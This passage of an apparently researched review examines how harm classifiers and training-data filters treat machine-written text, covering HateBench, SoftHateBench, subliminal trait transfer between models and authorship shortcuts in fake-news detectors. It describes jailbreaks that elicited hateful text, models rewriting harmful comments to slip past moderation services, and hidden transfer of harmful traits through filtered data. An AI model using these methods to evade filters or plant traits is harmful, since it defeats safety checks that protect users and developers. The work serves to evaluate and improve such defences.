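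This finding also agrees with older tests on human-written text. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, gave Perspective 18 harmless sentences with swear words, and it rated all 18 as toxic. They designed the test to exploit Perspective's weaknesses, so the rate for everyday swearing may be lower. They also describe an earlier experiment in which adding one swear word to "You are great" raised the toxicity score from 0.03 to 0.82. Perspective's trouble with profanity therefore started well before GPT-4 and affects human writers too.

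Much of the profanity in HateBench probably came from the experiment's two jailbreaks, both of which told the model to play a foul-mouthed chatbot and put more than two swear words in every sentence. A model that followed these instructions when asked to say something good about a group would produce praise full of swearing. Shen and colleagues don't report how much of the profanity came from jailbroken requests. A clinic that uses a model to write its web pages would be unlikely to give such instructions.

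The result is therefore weak evidence of how detectors classify GPT-4's ordinary prose. It also depends on the detector, since TweetHate's F1 fell only slightly, from 0.840 to 0.824.

### A reproduction with newer models

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They first reran the detectors on the original 7,838 texts and got similar results. Perspective's F1 was 0.819, compared with 0.821 before, and TweetHate again ranked first.

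Becker and colleagues also found the drop on GPT-4's texts. They report an F1 for Perspective of 0.933 on GPT-3.5's texts and 0.613 on GPT-4's. These figures seem to be F1 for the hateful texts alone, which would explain why the fall looks steeper than in the original study. Calculated the same way, the original results give 0.93 and 0.61, so the two studies agree almost exactly.

The exception was Detoxify (Unbiased), whose recall rose from 0.760 to 0.917 with hardly any more false alarms. A different threshold alone would rarely raise recall that much with so few extra false alarms, so the two teams may have used different versions of the model or different scores from it.

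Becker and colleagues then generated 16,524 new responses using the six original models plus GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS (an open model from OpenAI) and Mistral-Instruct (a small open model from the French developer Mistral). The set was too large to label by hand, so they used another language model, GPT-5-mini. It labeled 5,054 responses as hateful, 5,899 as harmless and 5,571 as refusals.

To check these labels, the researchers also had GPT-5-mini label the original texts. Its labels differed from the human ones on 13.6% of the texts, with 18% of the harmless texts labelled hateful and 7% of the hateful texts labelled harmless. The researchers also labelled 900 of the new responses themselves. GPT-5-mini's labels differed from theirs on 12.4% of these, and about one in five of its "hate" labels was wrong.

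Those errors distort the detectors' scores on the new texts. A detector that made no mistakes would not flag the harmless texts that GPT-5-mini had called hateful, and the scoring would count each of them as a miss. At the error rates in the hand-labelled sample, it would get a recall of about 0.79 and a precision of about 0.92. On the new texts, seven of the eight detectors did have higher precision than recall, the reverse of the original pattern. Faulty labels alone could produce that reversal, so it isn't good evidence that detectors now miss more hate. The newer version of OpenAI's Moderation had the highest F1, at 0.891, but Becker and colleagues suspect that it benefited from sharing a developer with GPT-5-mini.

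The new set can't show whether detectors miss hate from OpenAI's newer models, because it has no texts labeled "hate" from GPT-4, GPT-5-nano or GPT-OSS. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS each refused more than 1,500 of 1,836 requests, and GPT-4 refused 1,137. GPT-4 had written 321 hateful texts in the original study, but neither jailbreak worked on it any longer. Becker and colleagues nevertheless write that detectors do worse on newer models "such as GPT4 or GPT5". Recall can't be calculated without hateful texts, so any weakness on GPT-5-nano's texts could only be false alarms.

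All the hateful texts in the new set came from GPT-3.5 or from open models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer. Mistral-Instruct wrote the most, 1,253. Hateful machine-written text on the web may have similar sources, since people who want such text can choose a model that doesn't refuse. But the set leaves out larger open models, which might write hate that is harder to spot.

Becker and colleagues also report many false alarms on positive statements about gay people. In one wrongly flagged text, the writer calls gay people awesome and is glad to be gay. They count 87 hateful texts about this group that Perspective caught and 508 harmless ones that it wrongly flagged. Every other detector except BERT-HateXplain had a similar problem, which fits moderation tools' general reliance on identity terms.

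The size of the problem is doubtful, though. The new set has only 314 texts about gay people, so the 508 false alarms must include other texts. The problem also disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with the original study's results, and they blame the thresholds they had chosen.

### Machine-written and human-written hate compared

For a comparison with human text, Shen and colleagues ran the detectors on 39,565 comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. All eight had a lower F1 on these comments than on the machine-written texts overall. Seven also did worse on the comments than on GPT-4's texts. The exception was Perspective, which scored 0.679 on the comments and 0.621 on GPT-4's texts. Because the human and machine-written collections differ in nearly everything besides who wrote them, the comparison doesn't establish that detectors handle machine-written text better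 than human text.

The machine-written texts are responses to prompts for a statement about a named group, and half of the prompts are for abuse. Most of the responses therefore identify their target explicitly. A comment, by contrast, may be a sarcastic reply to a post that is missing from the detector's input.

The labels differ too. Three specialists labelled the machine-written texts, while 11,143 paid online workers labelled the comments. According to *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), a statistical model combined ten survey-style ratings into one continuous score, adjusting for how severely each rater judged. Any F1 on these comments therefore depends on the cutoff chosen between hateful and harmless.

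F1 also changes with the share of hateful texts, even when a detector's error rates stay the same. Perspective misses 13% of the hateful machine-written texts and wrongly flags 22% of the others, which gives an F1 of 0.82 when 46% of the texts are hateful. If only 10% were hateful, the same error rates would give 0.66. Perspective could therefore score 0.82 on machine-written texts and 0.679 on human comments even if its error rates were the same on both.

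Thresholds add more uncertainty. The original paper doesn't state them, so Becker and colleagues had to infer them from the published scores. For their own tests, they used the threshold that gave each detector its highest F1. HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain did well only within a narrow range of thresholds. Detectors like these could fail on human comments just because their thresholds were tuned on machine-written texts.

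Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial detectors on four collections of text, each balanced between hateful and harmless examples. One collection, ToxiGen, consists of machine-written statements that express prejudice without slurs. The table shows their error rates for one of the detectors, Perspective, with HateBench added.

| Collection | Written by | Style of the hate | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
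|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBench | Models | Mostly explicit | 13% | 22% |
| ToxiGen | Models | Subtle | 75% | 1% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | People | Subtle | 55% | 22% |
| HateXplain | People | Explicit, short | 21% | 42% |
| Civil Comments | People | Explicit, longer | 21% | 3% |

The two machine-written collections give opposite results. Perspective misses few hateful texts in HateBench but most of those in ToxiGen, where it also raises almost no false alarms. Depending on which collection they used, a researcher could conclude that detectors flag too much machine-written text or too little.

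Comparing the two subtle collections removes part of the difference in explicitness. Perspective's miss rate was still 20 percentage points higher for machine-written hate than for human-written hate, and three of the other four services also missed more of the machine-written hate. Yet Perspective was better at ranking hateful texts above harmless ones in ToxiGen than in the human collection (an AUC of 83% against 74%, where 50% is guessing). It seems to have given low scores to hateful and harmless machine-written texts alike, so a threshold suited to human text missed most of the hate. A lower threshold would catch more of it. The two collections also have different sources and labellers, so authorship may not be the reason for the low scores.

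### From prompted statements to web pages

Training-data filters work on whole pages, and most HateBench texts don't resemble those. Half of them have 50 words or fewer. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than about 80 words of main text, and the rules for Olmo 3 removed pages with fewer than five sentences. Such rules would remove many HateBench texts before they reached a harm classifier.

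Short texts also avoid problems that arise on long pages. Hartmann and colleagues note in their review of Perspective that it scored only the first 501 characters of any input, or about 80 words. That covers most HateBench texts in full, but less than a tenth of the 900-word fasting article unless the developer splits the page into pieces, as Mendu and colleagues did.

Some classifiers also react too strongly to isolated words in a long document. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes texts that scored as high as 0.99 for toxicity, though the researchers would not have called them toxic. The classifiers responded to words about violence and ignored literary style. In one long text covering several topics, a few words seemed to be enough to produce a high score.

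The error rates measured on HateBench would not hold on a real crawl, because every harmless text in HateBench is about an identity group and many contain swearing. An ordinary page about drain repair does not discuss such a group or contain swearing. If the rates did hold, and 4.1% of pages were toxic, as in Mendu and colleagues' sample, Perspective would miss 13% of the toxic pages and flag 22% of the others. It would remove about a quarter of the crawl, and only 14% of the removed pages would be toxic.

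Even for human text, a detector's results on test collections are a poor guide to its performance in use. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *HATEDAY* that biases in how researchers build these collections leave real-world performance unclear. They built a sample representing all posts on Twitter in one day. A comparable test for filters would need a random sample of machine-written pages that people have labeled for harm.

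Any such test on Perspective has to be run by December 31, 2026, when Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the service, will close it, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Comparisons over time were already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a record of the changes. When researchers rescored one widely used set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%, according to a review by Hartmann and colleagues. They have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million existing texts, but these don't cover new machine-written pages.

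HateBench's texts also come from people who made plain requests and wanted plain answers. Both Shen and colleagues and Becker and colleagues found that deliberate rewording sharply lowers detection. But text can differ from HateBench's even when the writer isn't trying to evade a filter. A company or campaign that publishes machine-written articles has reasons to keep them polite. Becker and colleagues cite SoftHateBench, a newer benchmark of hostile arguments in civil language, as evidence that many detectors of explicit hate fail on such text.

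## Harm that fluent text carries without hostile words

Most hateful texts in HateBench name their target and insult it, but the main argument that filters under-flag machine-written text concerns harm that is harder to spot. According to this argument, harm classifiers learn to react to surface cues such as slurs, swear words and the names of groups. A fluent language model can make the same hostile or dangerous claim without those cues, so its text gets through filters that would have caught cruder wording.

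Harmful machine-written text can avoid hostile words, but this doesn't show that filters under-flag it, because people can write polite propaganda too. Researchers need evidence that harmful machine-written text is subtler on average than harmful text written by people, or that filters miss more of it even when both are equally subtle.

### How much classifiers depend on surface cues

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), summarizing earlier research, describes toxicity classifiers as too reliant on individual words and brittle on unfamiliar text. Hartmann and colleagues measured how much each word added to the scores of the five commercial services they tested, and found that the services often relied on a group's name, such as "black", to predict hate. Relying on names causes errors in both directions, because harmless text about a group usually contains its name and hateful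 text can leave it out. For example, one statement in ToxiGen ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a group.

On average, the five services missed 13% and 17% of the hate in the two collections of explicit human-written hate, 40% in the subtle human-written collection and 52% in ToxiGen. The ToxiGen average may be too low. For OpenAI's service on ToxiGen, Hartmann and colleagues report a miss rate of 33%, an accuracy of 70.3% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. But if a collection is half hateful and half harmless, that accuracy and false positive rate imply a miss rate of about 54%. Using that rate would raise the five-service average to 56%.

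So subtlety adds at least 23 percentage points among human-written texts, and machine authorship might add another 12 to 17. Perspective seemed to give all ToxiGen texts low scores, which may explain part of the second gap. Consistent with this, the five services together also flagged only 14% of ToxiGen's harmless texts, compared with 25% of the harmless texts in the subtle human collection.

ToxiGen contains about 274,000 statements on 13 minority groups, according to *When to Invoke* (2026). *The Scales of Justitia* (2025) describes how ToxiGen's creators produced some of them by using a toxicity classifier adversarially against the language model as it wrote. Those statements are designed to be hard for classifiers, which would raise the miss rate even if machine authorship made no difference.

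### SoftHateBench

In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) varied how openly a text expresses a hostile conclusion while keeping the conclusion the same. They had language models turn each of 4,745 hateful social media posts into an argument that appeals to shared values, such as public safety, and leads readers to the same conclusion without stating it. Each argument also has two vaguer versions. One replaces the group's name with a coded reference, and the other reads like an ordinary post, with disclaimers and hints in place of open hostility.

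The table shows the average share of texts that each type of detector flagged as hate.

| Detector type | Original posts | Arguments from values | Coded group name | Veiled hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older hate classifiers (3) | 57.3% | 16.8% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT5-mini | 87.3% | 53.1% | 33.9% | 37.2% |
| Smaller general models (4) | 91.1% | 65.0% | 45.0% | 26.5% |
| Safety models (3) | 70.4% | 35.1% | 37.7% | 17.8% |
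| All 12 detectors | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

The older classifiers are the most similar to what a developer could practically run over a whole crawl, and they did worst. One of the three flagged only 25% of the original posts and none of the rewritten ones, so it may not have been a working detector for this task. The other two flagged an average of 73% of the original posts, 25% of the arguments and 10% of the versions with veiled hostility.

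Not every detector's score dropped. Qwen3Guard-4B, a safety model, flagged 58% of the original posts but 71% of the texts with coded group names. The high scores in the table are hard to interpret because Su and colleagues did not measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged every text would score 100% in every column.

Some of the rewritten texts may not be hateful. Three trained annotators checked 500 sets of texts, and a majority could infer a hostile position in 85% of the arguments, 76% of the texts with coded names and 64% of those with veiled hostility. A perfect detector would therefore flag only about 64% of the vaguest texts. Even if every text the detectors flagged was recognisably hostile, they would have caught at most 51%, 43% and 33% of the recognisably hostile texts in the three versions, still far below 77%.

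Su and colleagues also tested why the detectors fail. They gave three of the smaller general models the step that the text leaves unsaid, such as the claim that a certain group harms the community. With that step supplied, Qwen3-4B flagged 92.4% of the texts with veiled hostility, up from 23.0%. Adding the general rule behind the conclusion, for example that people should control whatever causes harm, raised the share to 94.2%. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise hate but don't work out the missing step.

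A simpler explanation for part of that gain is that the missing step is often itself a hostile statement, so supplying it adds the kind of open hostility that detectors already catch. Attaching the same statement to harmless texts would show how much of the gain comes from the statement alone.

### Subtlety or machine authorship

Detectors missed most of the rewritten texts in SoftHateBench, but this doesn't show that they under-flag machine-written text. The rewritten texts are both machine-written and subtler than the human-written originals, and the main comparison includes no equally subtle human-written posts to separate the effects of authorship and subtlety.

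Su and colleagues also required each argument to pass an external safety filter during generation. If that filter makes mistakes similar to those of the 12 detectors, this selection would lower the detectors' scores.

Language models wrote all three rewritten versions, so comparing them holds authorship constant. Detection fell from 43.5% for the plain arguments to 21.2% for those with veiled hostility. Subtlety alone can therefore cause a large drop. The original posts also include some implicit hate, and one of their sources, Latent Hatred, is made up of tweets from extremist groups.

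A better control may be the 155 real posts of this kind from X that Su and colleagues used in a separate check. They mixed these with 155 of their generated posts, and annotators told them apart 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. If detectors missed as many of the real posts as of the generated ones, that would suggest machine authorship makes little difference to detection when hate is this subtle.

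It is also unclear how often language models write such text outside a laboratory. Su and colleagues say that simply asking a model for it works badly because safety training suppresses hostile reasoning. Becker and colleagues got no hateful texts from OpenAI's newer models. Determined users have other options, such as reinforcement learning. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that used it to train language models to write implicit toxic text that evades standard classifiers.

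### False articles in a calm tone

It is easier to get language models to write false health claims than hate speech. According to *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), models can produce large numbers of misleading blog posts about cancer, with invented citations and versions for different audiences. Such posts need not contain slurs or threats. HarmFormer classifies health disinformation as ideological harm, but its recall for that category is only 0.57.

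Large models do much better when asked directly. In *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs* (2025), researchers asked models whether a response contained the false health claim that a user had tried to elicit. Gemini agreed with human labels in 100% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 95%. Agreement fell to 85% for both when the models also had to judge whether the response endorsed the claim. A smaller Llama model reached only 50% accuracy.

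Some models can detect fluent false text, but they are much bigger than HarmFormer. The drop to 85% matters for web pages too, because a filter has to separate an article that debunks a false cure from one that recommends it. The models also misclassified some personal stories on Reddit as misinformation, apparently because they treated one person's experience as a general medical claim.

There is less evidence on political articles. In SoftHateBench, detectors struggled most with hostility about politics, ideology and social class. Su and colleagues explain that such texts often look like policy proposals or arguments about values, which also makes them hard to distinguish from legitimate debate. A filter strict enough to remove them could also remove a lot of ordinary political writing.

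### An encyclopedic page with one false sentence

Suppose the wellness site has a language model rewrite its fasting article in the style of an encyclopedia. The new page has a neutral tone, section headings and a list of references. It also includes the false claim that people with type 1 diabetes can stop taking insulin during a long fast. They need insulin even when they are not eating, and stopping it can kill them.

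Like the original article, this page would probably pass the address list and the heuristic rules. A harm classifier trained on insults and slurs would have nothing to detect. HarmFormer uses a wider definition of harm, but Mendu and colleagues based it on intent. They describe toxic health content as "malicious dissemination of health disinformation", and this page shows no sign of malice. The site's owner may believe every word. Labelling the page topical, or even safe, would arguably follow the scheme, so the failure wouldn't necessarily count as an error in HarmFormer's test results.

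A quality classifier might then give the page a high score, because developers often use encyclopedic or educational text as examples of good text when they train it. The classifier doesn't check the claim against medical knowledge. In a pipeline like Olmo 3's, a top score would put several copies of the false sentence in the training data.

Both filters would probably have treated this page the same way if a person had written it, so the example doesn't show that they miss more harm in model-written text than in equally subtle human text. Language models matter here because they make it easy to present a mistaken or invented claim in careful prose. If they increase the number of such pages, more harm reaches the corpus even though the filters treat human and model text alike.

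### A trait that no single page reveals

A doctor who reads the page can spot the false sentence about insulin. But in subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait that none of the examples mention. Cloud and colleagues first described this in 2025, in a paper that *Nature* published in 2026.

In one experiment, researchers told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. A filter removed the 23% to 38% of responses that weren't in the required format, and the researchers kept 10,000 responses for training. They trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on these numbers and asked it to name its favourite animal. The student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before the training, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). To check whether training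 on numbers by itself changes the answer, the researchers also trained a control student on numbers from a teacher that hadn't been told it loved owls.

The original experiments also used code and step-by-step mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. Teacher models trained to behave harmfully passed on that behaviour through numbers, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations.

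Transfer worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, or from models that behaved very similarly. A simplified version of the mathematics helps explain why. Suppose both start with the same parameters, and that giving the teacher its trait changes those parameters by a small amount *d*. The teacher's outputs on number prompts then change by roughly *Jd*, where *J* describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. A student that takes one small training step of size *η* to reduce its squared error on those outputs moves by:

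student's change = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is:

*d* · (*η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*) = *η* |*Jd*|² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so training on the teacher's numbers never moves the student directly away from the teacher and usually moves it a little closer. Some of that movement may affect the student's preference for owls. The guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting parameters, because its *J* is different and *d* has no special meaning for it.

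### What later experiments found

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in Qwen and found a weaker one in Gemma. Ministral, a European model, showed almost none. Politicians transferred more strongly than animals did. A Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher with that preference, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Some animals went the other way, with students naming dogs and elephants less often after training on numbers from teachers that loved them.

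In one test, a simple classifier was barely better than guessing at separating a biased teacher's numbers from a neutral teacher's, with an AUC of 0.53. A better classifier might separate them better, but neither set contains hostile content for a harm filter to detect.

Rewritten text is much more common on the web than lists of numbers, so Gisler and colleagues had teacher models paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. They kept only paraphrases that another model scored above 0.95 for faithfulness. A preference for dolphins still transferred, and was 19 percentage points higher in these students than in students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. Preferences for only two of the five animals transferred strongly, and the effect for owls was not significant. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in eight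 further tasks, again unevenly. In summarisation, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

The effect can also last for several rounds of training. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a fresh copy of Qwen on a biased teacher's filtered numbers, trained another on that copy's numbers, and continued for ten generations (*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*). The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% for the teachers to 56% after one generation and 21% after ten. The untrained model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers. The researchers chose two of their three starting teachers because a large share of their output passed the filter, so a typical chain may lose the trait faster.

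Researchers disagree somewhat about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, linked it to LoRA, a training method that freezes a model's parameters and trains a small add-on instead. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction given to a model before each conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with the system prompt from its training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, not far above the original model's 9%.

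Transfer did occur with full-parameter training in two later studies, Feng's *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank, Given the Right Learning Rate and Enough Data* (2026) and Tang, Anand and Paulo's *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). Transfer therefore doesn't require LoRA, although it depends heavily on training settings.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student need the same base model. They used number sequences and small models, mostly from the Pythia family. For each pairing, the table gives the share of students that preferred the target animal more than any control student did, and the median gain among those students.

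| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

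Transfer can thus occur without a shared base model, but the typical gain is then tiny. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

Ordinary prose may carry traits between different models more easily than numbers do. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025), Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues transferred positive sentiment about Ronald Reagan, Stalin and New York City between model families through normal-looking text. Gisler and colleagues point out that some associations with the subject survived that study's filtering, which a careful filter could detect.

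A model can even acquire a trait through the selection of its training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes using one model to pick 25,000 of 740,000 existing examples so that training on them would make a student model more flattering or more harmful. This worked across different models. The examples were pairs of better and worse answers for a late stage of training, and the researchers chose them to produce the trait, so the result doesn't show that ordinary quality filters do the same by accident.

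### How far this applies to a mixed web

None of these experiments trained a model from scratch on crawled pages. A new model normally starts from random parameters, so it doesn't share a base with the models that wrote some of the web's text. Its training text also comes from people and from many models with different instructions and biases. If one model had written a quarter of the machine-written pages in the August 2026 crawl, its text would be on about 6% of all pages, whereas the biased teacher in the owl experiment wrote every training response.

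Adding clean data can unexpectedly strengthen the effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a case where a trait did not transfer from biased data alone but did when clean data of the same kind was added. The trait then appeared mainly when a prompt contained a cue that had marked the biased examples. Unrelated data, which would make up most of a crawl, weakened the transfer but didn't completely stop it.

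A general crawl therefore seems unlikely to transfer a specific trait strongly by accident, though no one has measured this directly. The risk is higher when a developer has one model write or paraphrase training text for another with the same base, because the two share their starting parameters and the first may have written most of the data. Filtering that text for harmful content would not reliably remove the trait, so Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model wrote the data and testing that model for unwanted traits.

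## When a classifier treats authorship or wording as a sign of harm

A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn any feature that separates the harmful ones from the harmless ones, even one that has nothing to do with harm. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe shortcuts as superficial cues that correlate with a label in the training data but are not a reason for it.

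If most of the harmful training examples are machine-written, a harm classifier may learn to treat the style of language models as a sign of harm. It would then flag too many harmless machine-written pages and miss some harmful human-written ones. If most of the harmful examples are crude posts by people, the classifier may learn to treat polished prose as safe, and it would then miss harmful machine-written pages that are polished.

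Apparent authorship alone can determine whether a classifier removes a page. Suppose that 60% of the harmful training examples are machine-written, but only 10% of the harmless ones. Machine authorship then multiplies the odds that a text is harmful by 6 (60/10), and human authorship multiplies them by 0.44 (40/90). If a page's content alone gives even odds of harm, the classifier would estimate the chance of harm at 86% if the page looks machine-written and 31% if it looks human-written. At a threshold of 0.5, it would remove the page only if it looked machine-written.

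Suppose instead that the harmful examples are mostly old forum posts, 5% of them machine-written, and the harmless ones are recent web pages, 24% of them machine-written. The same page would score 17% if it looks machine-written and 56% if it looks human-written. Both calculations assume that the classifier can recognise machine-written text and that it weighs authorship separately from content.

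### Fake-news detectors that flagged true articles

The clearest measurements of classifiers using authorship as a shortcut come from detectors of fake news, not of hate or dangerous instructions. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) started from human-written articles labeled real or fake. They gave ChatGPT the titles and descriptions of the fake articles and had it write new fake ones. Their larger dataset, GossipCop++, covers celebrity news and has 4,084 fake articles by people and 4,084 by ChatGPT. PolitiFact++ covers political news and has only 97 of each.

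Researchers trained ten detectors on real articles by people and fake articles by both people and ChatGPT. They then had ChatGPT paraphrase real articles and checked whether the detectors still recognised them as real. The table gives the detectors' average error on GossipCop++.

| Article | Written by | Error | Error after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | People | 13% | not compared |
| Real | ChatGPT (paraphrase) | 59% | 8% |
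| Fake | People | 34% | 26% |
| Fake | ChatGPT | 1% | not compared |

The fake-news detectors wrongly flagged 59% of the paraphrased real articles but 13% of the human-written ones. The worst detector, a version of the language model RoBERTa, flagged 76% and 19%. The paraphrases kept nearly the same meaning as the originals, so differences in topic or truth explain little of this gap. The human-written and ChatGPT-written fake articles are less comparable, because ChatGPT made up new details for its versions.

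A harm filter with these false positive rates would work partly as an AI-text detector. If 24% of harmless pages were machine-written before filtering, only about 13% of the harmless pages that remained would be.

The fix was to add paraphrased real articles to the training data, so that machine authorship no longer implied that an article was fake. False alarms on paraphrased real articles fell from 59% to 8%, and the detectors also missed fewer human-written fakes. The comparison leaves out the other two kinds of article, so the detectors may have become less accurate on those.

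The success of this fix suggests that the bias came from the training data, in which every machine-written article was fake. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, tested this by changing who wrote the training articles. These are results for the same type of RoBERTa detector:

| Real articles in training | Fake articles in training | Result |
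|---|---|---|
| Half by people, half by ChatGPT | All by people | Misses 80% of machine-written fakes and 20% of human-written ones |
| Half by people, half by ChatGPT | All by ChatGPT | Misses 74% of human-written fakes |
| All by ChatGPT | All by people | Misses 96% of machine-written fakes |
| All by ChatGPT | Two-thirds by people, one-third by ChatGPT | Misses 2% of machine-written fakes |

A detector can therefore be biased for or against machine-written text. One trained with machine-written text only among the real articles missed nearly all machine-written fakes, and adding a modest number of counterexamples removed the problem.

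When Su, Cardie and Nakov trained the detector only on human-written articles, both real and fake, it was almost as accurate on machine-written articles as on human-written ones. Changing the topic from celebrity news to political news lowered its accuracy far more, by 52 percentage points on real human-written articles.

Harm classifiers trained only on human text, such as the Jigsaw comments or old library books, could not have learned to associate machine authorship with either label, because they had no machine-written examples to learn from. They could still have learned to associate crude wording with harm.

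### Later tests

Wan and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that this kind of bias depends on the training data. They had a small Llama model rewrite both true and false items from 16 collections of misinformation, then arranged the data so that the link between rewriting and label differed between training and testing. The average accuracy of a detector based on BERT, an older language model, fell from 78% to 17%. Accuracy that far below chance means the detector was mostly relying on the style of the rewriting. In an ordinary training set-up, where rewriting gave no clue to the label, rewriting the items changed the detectors' accuracy only slightly.

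Wan and colleagues also prompted two general language models to judge the items, without training them on these collections. The models' accuracy fell by at most 4 points, from only 54% and 59%.

*Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (Das and Dodge, 2025) found small or mixed effects from paraphrasing. It tested 17 detectors on true and false COVID-19 news before and after models paraphrased it. All 17 did worse on the paraphrases, with average accuracy falling from 89% on the originals to 87% on paraphrases by GPT and 84% on those by Pegasus, an older model. The scores combine true and false items, so they don't show whether the detectors missed more fake news or flagged more true news as fake. Some paraphrases also changed the sentiment of the original, which may have caused some of the errors. On a second dataset, of politicians' statements, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in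 others, but the detectors were right only about a quarter of the time even on the originals.

Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, asked four large models whether real news articles were fake, then had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 of the celebrity articles in the style of hard news. GPT-5.2 labeled 11 of the originals and 16 of the rewritten versions fake. Seven articles became false alarms and two stopped being false alarms, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time. DeepSeek's total stayed at five, and the other two models made few mistakes on either version.

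An article's subject and genre had a clearer effect. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 21% of real celebrity articles and 12% of real hard news. For DeepSeek, the rates were 18% and 7%. Since rewriting the articles as hard news didn't reduce these errors overall, style alone probably doesn't explain them.

None of these later results shows a general bias against machine-written news. They fit the explanation that detectors become strongly biased when authorship predicts the label in their training data.

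### Harmful text that passes after a rewrite

The best evidence on harmful text shows that machine rewriting can get it past a filter. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase comments from the Jigsaw dataset and from political forums on Reddit, then compared how four commercial moderation services classified the originals and the paraphrases. Three of the services, Perspective, Clarifai's and OpenAI's, changed their label from "unsafe" to "safe" for most of the comments they had first flagged. After paraphrasing, OpenAI's still flagged only 35% of the Reddit comments it had flagged before. This matters for training as well as for social media, because OpenAI's service also screens data that customers use to fine-tune its models.

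To check whether the paraphrases had passed because they were no longer harmful, the researchers read 300 harmful comments after paraphrasing and judged that 35 had become harmless. Among the Reddit comments, 16% had become harmless, much less than the 65% that OpenAI's service reclassified.

Any rewording would probably cause some of the change, because a comment that scored just above the threshold can easily fall below it. Translating one sentence of a comment into German and back changed few labels, but that is a much smaller edit than a full paraphrase. The experiment shows that a model can reword harmful text so that it passes. It did not include rewrites by people, who might do equally well by making the same comments more polite.

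The evidence on phishing filters is also mixed. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an earlier study in which rephrasing by a language model substantially reduced the accuracy of several filters, including Gmail's. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.91 on 333 machine-written phishing emails for a detector trained only on older phishing and ordinary email, but the test had no matching set of human-written attacks. Both results are about catching phishing, so they don't show how often filters block legitimate machine-written email.

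### Group names, counter-speech and neutral statements

Classifiers' reliance on group names is better documented than their reliance on authorship. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services rely on such names, and they measured the effect by changing only the group's name in thousands of sentences and comparing the scores. Terms for LGBTQ people got higher hate scores than their counterparts for the majority group on every service. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for the broader label. Terms for Latino people, however, often scored lower than "white".

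This shortcut leads classifiers to flag harmless text. The table covers the four services tested besides Perspective. In each cell, the first figure is the share of harmless texts the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts it missed. For OpenAI on ToxiGen, the second figure is the corrected miss rate calculated earlier, not the published 33%.

| Collection | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
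|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (models, subtle) | 7% / 52% | 39% / 36% | 16% / 64% | 6% / 54% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (people, subtle) | 13% / 25% | 50% / 22% | 32% / 42% | 9% / 53% |
| HateXplain (people, explicit) | 44% / 20% | 77% / 4% | 61% / 10% | 41% / 9% |
| Civil Comments (people, explicit) | 8% / 8% | 58% / 2% | 20% / 28% | 17% / 26% |

Google's language service missed very little explicit hate, but it flagged at least half of the harmless texts in three of the four collections. The rates vary a lot by group. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, 200 of which were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless ones.

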